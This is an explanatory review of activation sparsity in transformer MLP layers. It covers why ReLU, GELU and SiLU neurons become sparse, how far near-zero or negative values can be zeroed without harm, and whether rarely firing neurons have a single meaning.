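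A different experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence about whether training favours zero outputs or zero slopes. With ReLU, a silent neuron has both, so Peng and colleagues separated them by designing activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is constant but not zero. They shifted this plateau up or down and left or right by 1.6, and trained a ViT with each version. In the deeper layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero in most cases, because the pre-activations moved onto the plateau wherever it was. At least 70% of the outputs were nonzero in most layers.

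This result counts against the simplest reading of Li and colleagues' argument, that training makes activations small. It suggests that activations become small in ReLU networks because ReLU is flat where its output is zero. The evidence is limited because Peng and colleagues chose activation functions and added extra biases to exaggerate the effect, and used a small image dataset. Their conclusion also applies less neatly to GELU, which has no plateau. GELU's slope is near zero for very negative inputs and at the bottom of its dip, where its output is furthest below zero.

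Peng and colleagues then used the equation to make networks sparser. They changed the activation function, kept the layer inputs from shrinking and added biases that made the training noise more varied. In T5-Base, the share of nonzero values on test data fell from 29.9% to 18.0%, and the test loss improved slightly. In a ViT, the share fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, with a small loss of accuracy. These results support their theory, but the new activation function and biases also changed what the networks could compute.

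This experiment also shows why sparsity percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Its unmodified T5-Base had about 30% nonzero values, whereas Li and colleagues reported 2.7% for a ReLU model of the same size, although both groups trained on the same collection of web text for 100,000 steps. The degree of sparsity evidently depends on training details that can't be inferred from the model's name or activation function.

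Another theory attributes sparsity to large update steps. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, observed that large steps can make the weights jump back and forth between the sides of a valley in the loss. The loss then stops falling for a while, but the random motion gradually moves the weights towards sparse solutions. The longer they kept the steps large, the sparser the representations became. Their mathematical justification covers simple models. Higher learning rates also made neurons sparser in Li and colleagues' experiments with two-layer networks, which is consistent with the theory. But researchers usually train transformers with Adam-type methods rather than plain SGD. Li and colleagues could not train T5 or ViT effectively with SGD, so they compared the two methods on ResNets. Both produced sparse activations, and Adam's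 were at least as sparse as SGD's in most layers.

Robustness to noise can also lead to sparsity. If a neuron's pre-activation is far below zero, a small disturbance to its input doesn't change its output. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness (2023)* argues that sparsity is a necessary step towards robustness against small changes in a network's hidden values and weights, which for a well-trained network is approximately equivalent to flatness. The paper also cites work by Bricken and colleagues, in which adding noise to the training examples made networks sparser, and a later paper led by Andriushchenko on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat minima. In two-layer networks, that method's gradients include a component that lowers pre-activations. Ordinary training uses neither method, so these results show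 what can increase sparsity but not what usually causes it.

When Li and colleagues penalised large activations in a ViT, the share of nonzero values fell from 5.67% to 4.52%, and accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise rose from 39.5% to 42.8%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Making a network sparser can therefore make it more robust, but this doesn't show that networks become sparse because robustness helps them during ordinary training.

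### ReLU and SiLU over the course of training

The theories above mostly concern ReLU, but current language models mostly use SiLU or GELU in gated layers. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) compared ReLU and SiLU by training gated language models with each function at five sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters.

Luo and colleagues counted how many neurons a model needs, because counting zeros would have made the SiLU models look completely dense. On each token, they skipped the neurons whose contribution to a layer's output fell below a threshold. They set each layer's threshold so that all layers had the same relative error, and raised that error until perplexity had risen by 1%. The activation ratio is the share of neurons that remain.

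With ReLU, the activation ratio fell as training continued. With SiLU, it rose. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to each model, with D as the number of training tokens in billions:

ReLU: A(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

In both formulas, A₀ is the ratio that the model would approach with unlimited data. According to the fitted curves for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the ReLU ratio from about 9.8% to 9.2% and raises the SiLU ratio from about 32% to 38%. The limits hardly depend on model size:

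| Parameters | ReLU limit | SiLU limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |

A trained SiLU model therefore needs about five times the share of its neurons on each token that a ReLU model needs. The two performed about equally well. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU and SiLU models scored 60.0% and 59.6% on commonsense reasoning, and 53.2% and 54.8% on reading comprehension.

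SiLU's wide dip may partly explain the opposite trends, since a fall in pre-activations that silences ReLU neurons can leave SiLU neurons with outputs large enough to matter. Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a finding about how ReLU networks become sparse during training may not hold for SiLU networks.

The activation ratio also differs from the share of nonzero values in ReLU networks. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the activation ratio was 61% lower. More than half of the neurons that fired on a typical token could therefore be skipped with little loss in performance.

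Li and colleagues found that larger models are sparser, while Luo and colleagues found that size matters little, which may be because they scaled their models differently. Li and colleagues changed depth or width alone, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the proportions of their models similar as they grew. When Luo and colleagues did vary the proportions of a small ReLU model, narrower and deeper versions were sparser up to a point, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result on depth.

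Developers can also make models much sparser on purpose. *ProSparse* (2024) describes a method that replaces the SiLU in an existing model with ReLU and then gradually increases a penalty on activity. In LLaMA2-7B this produced 89.3% sparsity with performance comparable to the original.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated ReLU models from scratch with an L1 penalty, which adds the average absolute post-activation value to the loss. A neuron's activity therefore raises the loss unless it improves the predictions enough to compensate. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model without the penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active on each token, or 16%. With a mild penalty, the average fell below 30, or about 0.5%, and mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the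 penalty. Performance began to decline when the average fell below about 0.5%. With the strongest penalty, less than one neuron per layer was active on average.

Cetin and colleagues describe the advantage of SiLU and similar functions over ReLU as minor but consistent. They chose ReLU because its exact zeros let a program skip computation. Their results also show that ordinary training leaves many more neurons active than a model of this size needs. The 16% of neurons active in their unpenalised model is therefore a result of how it was trained, not a measure of how many neurons the task requires.

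### Differences between layers and tokens

Sparsity varies widely between layers, which an average over the whole model hides. In Li and colleagues' T5 and ViT models, the first few and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model with the mild penalty, the first two layers were instead the least active, and activity then rose to a broad peak in the first half of the network. The models differed in architecture and training objective, and only Cetin and colleagues' model had a penalty, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. No single pattern across depth seems to hold for all ReLU transformers.

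Cetin and colleagues suggest that the peak reflects reasoning and knowledge retrieval, because earlier research placed much of that processing in similar layers. The match in location is only indirect evidence, since counting active neurons doesn't show what they compute.

The number of active neurons varied even more from token to token. Within a single layer, the highest count for any token was often more than ten times the average. Among common tokens, those with the fewest active neurons included parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text after these tokens is easy to predict. The common tokens with the most active neurons included "formaldehyde", "Vermont" and "Greeks". The first tokens in a passage also activated far more neurons than later ones.

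Cetin and colleagues interpret this as the model doing more computation where a token carries more information or has little context before it. The examples fit that interpretation, although they come from the two extremes of the list. They also show that population sparsity depends on the input in a regular way. But two tokens could each activate 30 neurons without sharing any, so the count alone is little help in interpreting a particular neuron.

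### Sparsity when there is nothing to learn

Activations can become sparse even when a network has learned nothing meaningful. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks on an endless supply of random images with random labels from ten classes. The networks' accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, yet the share of active neurons was close to zero. Since the images contain no information about the labels, the best prediction is the same for every image. A neuron that responds to some images but not others can only add error, so training silenced the neurons.

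The ViT trained on a fixed set of random images differs slightly because it could memorise individual examples. A neuron in that network might fire rarely and quite reliably, but on images with nothing in common. Such a neuron could have the same lifetime sparsity as one that detects dogs.

Networks trained on noise can be about as sparse as language models, so a low firing rate alone is not evidence that a neuron represents a meaningful feature. Many neurons in language models may still respond to something specific, because text has structure. To show that a particular neuron does, researchers have to examine which inputs activate it and how its output affects the model's predictions.

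## Whether near-zero values can be treated as zero

GELU and SiLU neurons almost never output exactly zero, so any count of silent neurons in a current language model assumes that some nonzero values can be treated as zero. Researchers test this assumption by setting values to zero and measuring how much the model's performance drops. The result depends on which values they remove. Most models are little harmed when about half or more of their post-activation values are removed, starting with the smallest, but removing the negative values of 1% of neurons can ruin a model's performance on some tests of grammar.

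### Removing the smallest values

Szatkowski and colleagues use a rule called top-p, which has no fixed cut-off such as 0.05. It sorts a layer's values by absolute size and keeps the smallest set K of entries that satisfies

Σ_{i in K} |vᵢ| ≥ p · Σᵢ |vᵢ|

Everything outside K becomes zero. Suppose a layer has eight neurons with these values:

(2.0, −1.2, 0.8, −0.4, 0.3, −0.15, 0.1, −0.05)

The absolute values add up to 5.0. With p = 0.8, the kept ones must add up to at least 4.0, and the first three add up to exactly that. The rule removes the other five, for a sparsity of 62.5%. With p = 0.9, the rule also keeps −0.4 and 0.3, and sparsity drops to 37.5%.

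At p = 0.8, top-p removes a value of −0.4, which is well outside every cut-off considered earlier. If all eight values had the same size, it would remove only one of them. Top-p therefore removes many values only when a few large ones dominate the layer.

Szatkowski and colleagues tested a range of values for p, applying the same p in every layer without retraining, and measured average accuracy on nine tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and trivia. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives the results for pretrained models when the rule acts on one vector at a time: the post-activation values, the activated gate, the up-projection or the vector that enters the layer.

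| Model | Post-activation values | Activated gate | Up-projection | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 25.5% | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.3% |
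| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 25.9% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.2% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.7% | 48.0% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 54.1% |

Larger models generally tolerate the removal of a larger share of their values. Critical sparsity for post-activation values rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama, but unevenly in Qwen, where the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B model. Szatkowski and colleagues think this may be because width and depth don't increase together across the Qwen family.

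Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They kept the 30% of post-activation values with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. Perplexity increased by less than 3% in most of the models they tried.

The percentages depend on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, critical sparsity was about 51% on one commonsense reasoning test and 83% on another. A model's behaviour can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't show. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed more values from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its answers to general-knowledge questions tended to get longer, and its score fell because some ran past the length limit.

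The top-p rule is also sensitive to extreme values. If the eight-neuron layer had a ninth neuron with a value of 95, it would supply 95% of the total, and p = 0.95 would remove all the others. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such extreme values explain why a given p removed unusually many gate values in some layers of Gemma 3 27B. They consider their percentages lower bounds, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more without harm.

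### How much of this is due to the activation function

GELU and SiLU squeeze negative inputs towards zero, but this does not appear to explain why so many values can be removed. If it did, the activated gate should tolerate much more removal than vectors that have not passed through an activation function in that layer. In 10 of the 13 models, the layer's input tolerates more removal than the gate, and in the other three the gate tolerates at most about two percentage points more.

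The up-projection is a closer comparison because it has the same number of entries as the gate and supplies the other factor in each neuron's product. It tolerates more removal than the gate in 11 of the 13 models. The gate tolerates clearly more only in Gemma 3 27B. It also tolerates more in the instruction-tuned versions of the two largest Gemma models, and Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that gates may tolerate more removal than inputs in models above roughly 30 billion parameters.

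Liu and colleagues also tested methods that rank neurons by only one of the two factors, and the results support the same conclusion. When each method skipped 60% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B, the average score on six tasks fell from 76.1 to 59.6 with the gate ranking, but only to 73.6 with the up-projection ranking. The up-projection ranking did better in all ten models. One likely reason is that SiLU compresses all negative gate values into a narrow range, where their sizes carry little information about which neurons matter.

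Whether small values can be treated as zero therefore depends less on the shape of GELU or SiLU than one might expect. In almost any vector with a few large entries and many small ones, some of the small ones can be treated as zero. This is true of more of the post-activation values in a gated layer, because each is a product and is small whenever either factor is small.

Equal percentages in this comparison don't represent equal interventions, because removing one entry of the input changes every neuron slightly, whereas removing one gate value silences a single neuron. The models also differ in more than their activation functions. Luo and colleagues showed, by comparing ReLU and SiLU models, that the choice of function can still matter during training.

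### Removing negative values

Kong and colleagues selected values by sign, regardless of size. They wanted to know whether the negative side of GELU and SiLU contributes to the model's computation or only helps gradients flow during training. They focused on the unusual neurons mentioned earlier, whose pre-activations are furthest from a normal distribution.

To find them, they recorded each neuron's pre-activation, or the gate's pre-activation in gated layers, on every token of a sample of Wikipedia text. They rescaled the values to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed their Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match it. A neuron with exactly normally distributed values would score 0, and one whose rescaled values were half −1 and half 1 would score about 0.54.

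Kong and colleagues call the highest-scoring neurons "Wasserstein neurons". These neurons tend to have very different pre-activations on similar inputs, and choosing neurons directly by that property led to the same qualitative results.

The intervention replaces each selected neuron's pre-activation a with

a′ = max(a, 0)

The clamp sets negative gate values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In a gated layer, a gate of zero makes the product zero, so a clamped neuron outputs zero on every token where its gate would have been negative. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so selecting 1% means clamping about 143 in each layer.

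Clamping the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doubling it in Qwen3 8B required clamping the top 5%. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model that has become worse at predicting text in general might fail grammar tests for that reason alone. As a second control, Kong and colleagues therefore clamped the neurons with the most normal distributions, adding more of them until perplexity rose by as much as it had with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. (For the benchmark scores below, they clamped 40% in Llama.)

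Each item in the grammar tests is a pair of minimally different sentences, such as one with "the keys are" and one with "the keys is". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP covers many kinds of grammar. TSE covers subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that are grammatical only in certain contexts. The other tasks are eight multiple-choice benchmarks on science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, and the table gives the unweighted average of their published scores.

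| Model | Test | Unmodified | 1% of Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
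| | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE accuracy close to guessing. BLiMP scores fell by only about four or five points, so the damage was concentrated in certain constructions. The perplexity-matched control left grammar scores almost unchanged but lowered scores on the other tasks much more. Clamping random neurons changed the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points.

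Kong and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation, in which each intervention harms an ability that the other leaves largely intact. The description fits Llama and Mistral well. In Qwen, the Wasserstein clamp still harmed grammar more than the control did, but by a smaller margin, and the two interventions reduced the other scores about equally (2.0 and 1.7 points).

Further tests on Llama support a link with grammar. Compared with the control, the clamp raised prediction error most on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and much less on nouns and main verbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error on sentences with words like "ever" by 20%.

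Kong and colleagues also flipped the negative outputs to positive values of the same size. Doing this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, which was worse than removing the neurons' positive outputs. They take this as evidence that the sign itself carries essential information. However, flipping a value changes it twice as much as setting it to zero, so we should expect some extra damage.

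It is also unclear whether the clamp removes information or a constant. If a neuron outputs around −0.2 on most tokens, later layers may have adapted to that offset, and removing it could cause harm even if it carries no information about the current token. Replacing the negative outputs with their average would help distinguish the two possibilities, but none of the four modifications that Kong and colleagues compared did this.

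### Why both results can be true

Llama 3.1 8B can have 52% of its post-activation values set to zero on every token with almost no loss of accuracy, but it performs badly on TSE when the negative side of 1% of its neurons is removed. This is partly because a gated neuron with a negative gate can still have a large post-activation value. For example, a gate pre-activation of −1.2 and an up-projection of 3 give about −0.83, which would be among the three largest values in magnitude in the eight-neuron example. Top-p would keep this value, but the clamp would remove it.

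The rules also differ in how they choose neurons. Top-p chooses again on each token, so it can keep a neuron that matters only occasionally whenever that neuron's value is large. The clamp affects the same neurons on every token, and Kong and colleagues picked them because they were unusual. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the negative values of a typical neuron. The random control suggests that removing the negative values of a random 1% of neurons does little harm, although clamping 40% of the most ordinary neurons in Llama did considerable harm.

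The two studies also measured different abilities. None of Szatkowski and colleagues' nine tasks tests grammar. Kong and colleagues used seven of those tasks alongside TSE, and on those seven, Mistral kept 98.8% of its average score after the Wasserstein clamp. The clamped model would have narrowly missed the 99% criterion for critical sparsity, even though it scored barely above chance on TSE. A high critical sparsity therefore can't rule out damage to an ability that the chosen tasks barely test. Liu and colleagues' perplexity result is more reassuring, because removing the smallest 70% of values usually didn't raise perplexity sharply, whereas the Wasserstein clamp did.

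Some negative values matter even in an ordinary GELU layer, where all of them are small. Kong and colleagues clamped the top 5% of Wasserstein neurons in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, at several points in its training. Clamping increased grammar errors more at later checkpoints, when the neurons' distributions had moved further from normal.

They examined one neuron in this model to see how small values could be useful. They formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most relative to how similar the inputs were, including "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative but one was much lower than the other. For example, pre-activations of −0.75 and −3 would produce GELU outputs of −0.170 and −0.004. Later layers can use that difference, but the clamp sets both outputs to zero.

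This mechanism seems to be less common in Llama, where the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. Clamping did more damage in layers with more negative pairs, but Kong and colleagues warn that this could be partly an artefact, because clamping erases the difference within those pairs.

Together, the experiments support treating a value as zero for most purposes if it is small compared with the other values on the same token, but not just because its pre-activation is negative. Even then, the approximation can fail, because small contributions from many neurons can add up.

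### Reading a neuron before or after the activation function

Some differences between negative pre-activations matter, but others disappear in the activation function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a neuron that illustrates this, from a small GELU model trained on simple stories with most of its weights forced to zero. Before GELU, the neuron's values average −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on speech verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are".

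From the pre-activations alone, one might conclude that the neuron distinguishes two groups of words, speech verbs at one end and forms of "to be" at the other. The distances from the average are similar, about 5.7 for a speech verb at 3.7 and 5 for "is" at −7. After GELU they are very different:

| Token | Pre-activation | GELU output | Change in output from the average input |
|---|---|---|---|
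| Typical speech verb | 3.7 | 3.700 | +3.745 |
| Token at the average | −2.0 | −0.046 | 0 |
| "is" or "are" | −7.0 | −0.000000000009 | +0.046 |

Compared with a token with an average pre-activation, "is" raises the neuron's output by 0.046, about one eightieth of the change that a speech verb produces. The output rises because −7 is far to the left of GELU's dip, where the function is close to zero. Later layers receive only the output, so they have almost no way to use this neuron to distinguish "is" from any other token on which it is inactive.

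The distance a pre-activation moves is thus a poor measure of the move's effect. Going from −2 to −7 changes the GELU output by 0.046, while going from −0.75 to −3, less than half as far, changes it by 0.166. This is why the grammatical distinctions that Kong and colleagues found can matter even though the strong response to "is" and "are" may not. With SiLU instead of GELU, going from −2 to −7 would change the activated gate by about 0.23, which a large up-projection could turn into a substantial change in the neuron's value.

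Some of the inputs that lower the speech-verb neuron's pre-activation may still be useful. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights by removing each one and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Six of the weights respond to speech verbs and raise the pre-activation. Three lower it on words such as "thought", "believed" and "understood". Another is associated with "would" and "could", although its description failed their interpretability test.

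Lowering the pre-activation on "thought" can affect the output if the neuron would otherwise fire. For instance, moving it from 1 to −2 changes the output from 0.84 to −0.05. Once the pre-activation is well below zero, lowering it further changes little on that token, though it provides a margin against other inputs that might push it back up. The very low values on "is" and "are" may not be a response to those words specifically. Seven of the 20 weights respond to commas and full stops, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think these explain much of the effect, since "is" and "are" often come just after punctuation in the stories.

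The pre-activation therefore shows how strongly the input favours or opposes firing and, if the neuron is silent, how close it is to becoming active, while the post-activation value shows what the neuron passes on. Gurnee and colleagues used values recorded immediately after GELU when they trained simple classifiers to detect properties of text from small sets of neurons. Such a classifier could easily use the speech-verb neuron to detect "announced" or "said", but the neuron would be nearly useless for detecting "is".

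## When rare firing gives a neuron one meaning

The speech-verb neuron seems to have a clear meaning because its highest values occur on words such as "announced" and "whispered". Most claims about what a neuron represents start from this kind of evidence. But a neuron's highest values are a small and unusual sample of its behaviour, so whether rare firing goes with a single meaning depends partly on how researchers test for one.

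### Testing what a neuron means

The quickest test is to read the text that activates a neuron most strongly. In their work on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues showed evaluators about 20 snippets on which a neuron fired heavily. The evaluators marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, so the test can cover hundreds of neurons.

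It also makes neurons look more interpretable than they are. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, or 100,000 times in a sample of 100 million tokens. An evaluator sees only a tiny fraction of those firings, all from the top of the range. If the neuron's value is about 5 on legal text and about 1 on recipes, the evaluator sees only legal text, even if recipes account for most of the firings. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the test for this reason. The snippets also leave out most text that fits the rule but doesn't activate the neuron, so a neuron that responds to only some legal text can look like a general detector of legal text.

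The result can also depend on which text the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. For randomly chosen coordinates of that vector, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four collections of text. For coordinate 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported events, while those from online novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

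Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But each coordinate averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also agreed on a pattern for 82% of random directions in the vector space, so the coordinates were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the vectors are arranged. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one small neighbourhood, so they share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent it. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns.

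These are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not MLP neurons. No activation function acts on them individually, which may be why random directions did equally well. But unrepresentative text is also a problem for MLP neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

In a more demanding test, researchers divide the whole range of a neuron's values into bands, read examples from each band, and check whether the same description still fits when the neuron responds weakly. This follows the definition of a monosemantic neuron more closely, but it takes much longer.

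Automated scoring saves some of that time. A language model reads examples of a neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "legal text". A model then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on held-out text, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the description is too broad, the model predicts firing where there is none and the score falls, which reveals an error that reading the top examples misses.

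Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a simpler automated test with ready-made labels, such as whether a token contains a digit or what part of speech it is. For each label, they calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β)·σ²(v | y = 0) + β·σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 on tokens with the label and 0 on all others, and β is the share of tokens with the label. The result is 1 if the label predicts the activation perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help.

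Both kinds of score give most of their weight to large values. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on one token in 1,000, always in legal text, and a value of 1 on another token in 1,000, always in recipes. Its value is 0 everywhere else. The description "legal text" achieves a correlation of 0.98 and explains 96% of the variance, although half of the neuron's firings are on recipes. A high score therefore shows that a description covers the neuron's strong responses, but researchers still have to examine the weak ones separately.

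### When a GELU neuron counts as off

Researchers need a rule for when a GELU neuron is firing before they can say what it fires on. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as firing when its activation is above zero, which gives the same firing rate as applying ReLU to the same pre-activations.

This rule is convenient, but it doesn't sort outputs by size. It counts a neuron as on at a pre-activation of 0.1, where the output is 0.054, and as off at −0.75, where the output is −0.17, more than three times as far from zero. A neuron whose pre-activation rises from −3 to −0.75 on German text therefore never fires on German under this rule, although Kong and colleagues' grammar experiments suggest that models use some differences of this kind.

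A test over a GELU neuron's whole range therefore has to include negative values. Researchers can instead study only the values above a high cut-off, such as 0.5, but then they learn only whether the neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active.

### The argument from sparsity

The idea that sparse activity makes components meaningful is older than the transformer. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a sparse coding algorithm on photographs of nature. The algorithm learned to describe each patch of an image as a sum of a few items from a dictionary, and those items came to resemble edges at particular positions and angles. In 1999, Lee and Seung applied non-negative matrix factorisation to pictures of faces. This method approximates data as a sum of components with no negative entries or weights. Because no component could cancel another, the algorithm found parts of faces, such as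 eyes and mouths.

The corresponding argument for MLP neurons has two premises:

- **The activation function favours features that line up with neurons.** It acts on each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron also has its own threshold. If a feature is spread over many neurons, it has to share their thresholds with other features.
- **A low bias silences a neuron except on its best-matching input.** A neuron with input vector w and bias b has a positive pre-activation only when w · x > −b. The lower the bias, the more closely x has to match w.

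If both premises hold, a neuron that rarely fires should respond to one feature. But the inference fails if w matches two rare features equally well, because both can then pass the same threshold.

The comparison with the older methods is also imperfect, because sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation reconstruct their input under a constraint that shapes the components, whereas an MLP layer learns whatever helps the network predict its targets. Its neurons can come to fire rarely even when there is nothing to learn. Elhage and colleagues accept that activation functions encourage features to align with neurons, but expect the benefit of storing extra features to outweigh this effect in many cases.

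### Negative biases in toy networks

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested the argument in small networks whose features they had defined themselves. Each example was a list f of 512 features. Each feature was zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix P compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and the network had to recover the original list:

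h = φ(L₁Pf + b)

y = L₂h

loss = ‖f − y‖²

The main experiments used 512 features and 1,024 ReLU neurons, or two neurons for every feature. Because the features share 64 dimensions, a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up weak signals from others, which researchers call interference.

To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength, then divided the neuron's highest activation by the sum of its positive activations over all 512 features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

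Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. These networks had the same architecture and the same kind of data, so an activation function that acts on each neuron separately does not ensure that features line up with neurons.

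Monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. To test whether negative biases could steer training towards monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at an average of −1. The neurons' inputs were typically only about 1/8 at first, so no neuron fired and the network had no gradient to learn from. The researchers therefore shrank the biases gradually towards zero until neurons began to fire, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activity worked about as well.

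The negative bias kept the trained neurons from responding to interference. When a feature had a single monosemantic neuron, that neuron did not fire until the feature's value reached about 0.4, because a weaker signal was likely to be interference. In a network whose features were four times rarer, the threshold fell to about 0.3 because interference was less common.

The premise about low biases therefore holds up well in this setting, with some exceptions. Each network still had about 65 polysemantic neurons with positive biases. Together they added a small amount to each feature's output, in proportion to the feature's strength. This linear adjustment needs about as many neurons as the input has dimensions. The network with the highest learning rate also had a group of neurons with large negative biases. They were among its least active neurons, rarely firing even when several features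 were present. These neurons had no meaning, and Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the network wasn't using them.

The results also depended on having enough neurons. The networks that started with negative biases had a slightly lower loss than those that started near zero when there were more neurons than features, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a shortage of neurons. Making features more common had a similar effect. When a typical input contained about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

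The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to calculate the absolute value of each feature. A negative starting bias was no longer enough, and training also needed a high learning rate or biases that shrank more slowly.

### Why GELU networks do best with a bias near −1

With ReLU, the exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −1/8. With GELU, the share of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1. Jermyn and colleagues noted that this is just left of the GELU curve's lowest point but weren't sure why it worked best.

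The shape of the GELU curve may explain this. A selective neuron should barely react to interference but react strongly to its own feature. The table shows how much a GELU neuron's output changes when the input adds 0.125 or 2 to the pre-activation. A typical input adds about 0.125 at the start of training, and a strong match might add 2 after the weights have grown.

| Bias | Output with no input | Change from a weak input (0.125) | Change from a strong input (2) |
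|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.069 | +1.954 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | +0.004 | +1.288 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.008 | +1.000 |
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.011 | +0.046 |

At a bias of 0, more than half of the weak input passes through. With a bias near the bottom of the dip, the curve is almost flat, so the weak input has hardly any effect, while a strong input moves the pre-activation onto the steep part of the curve. At a bias of −2, even the strong input only raises the pre-activation to 0, where the output is also 0, so the neuron's output barely differs between its feature and interference.

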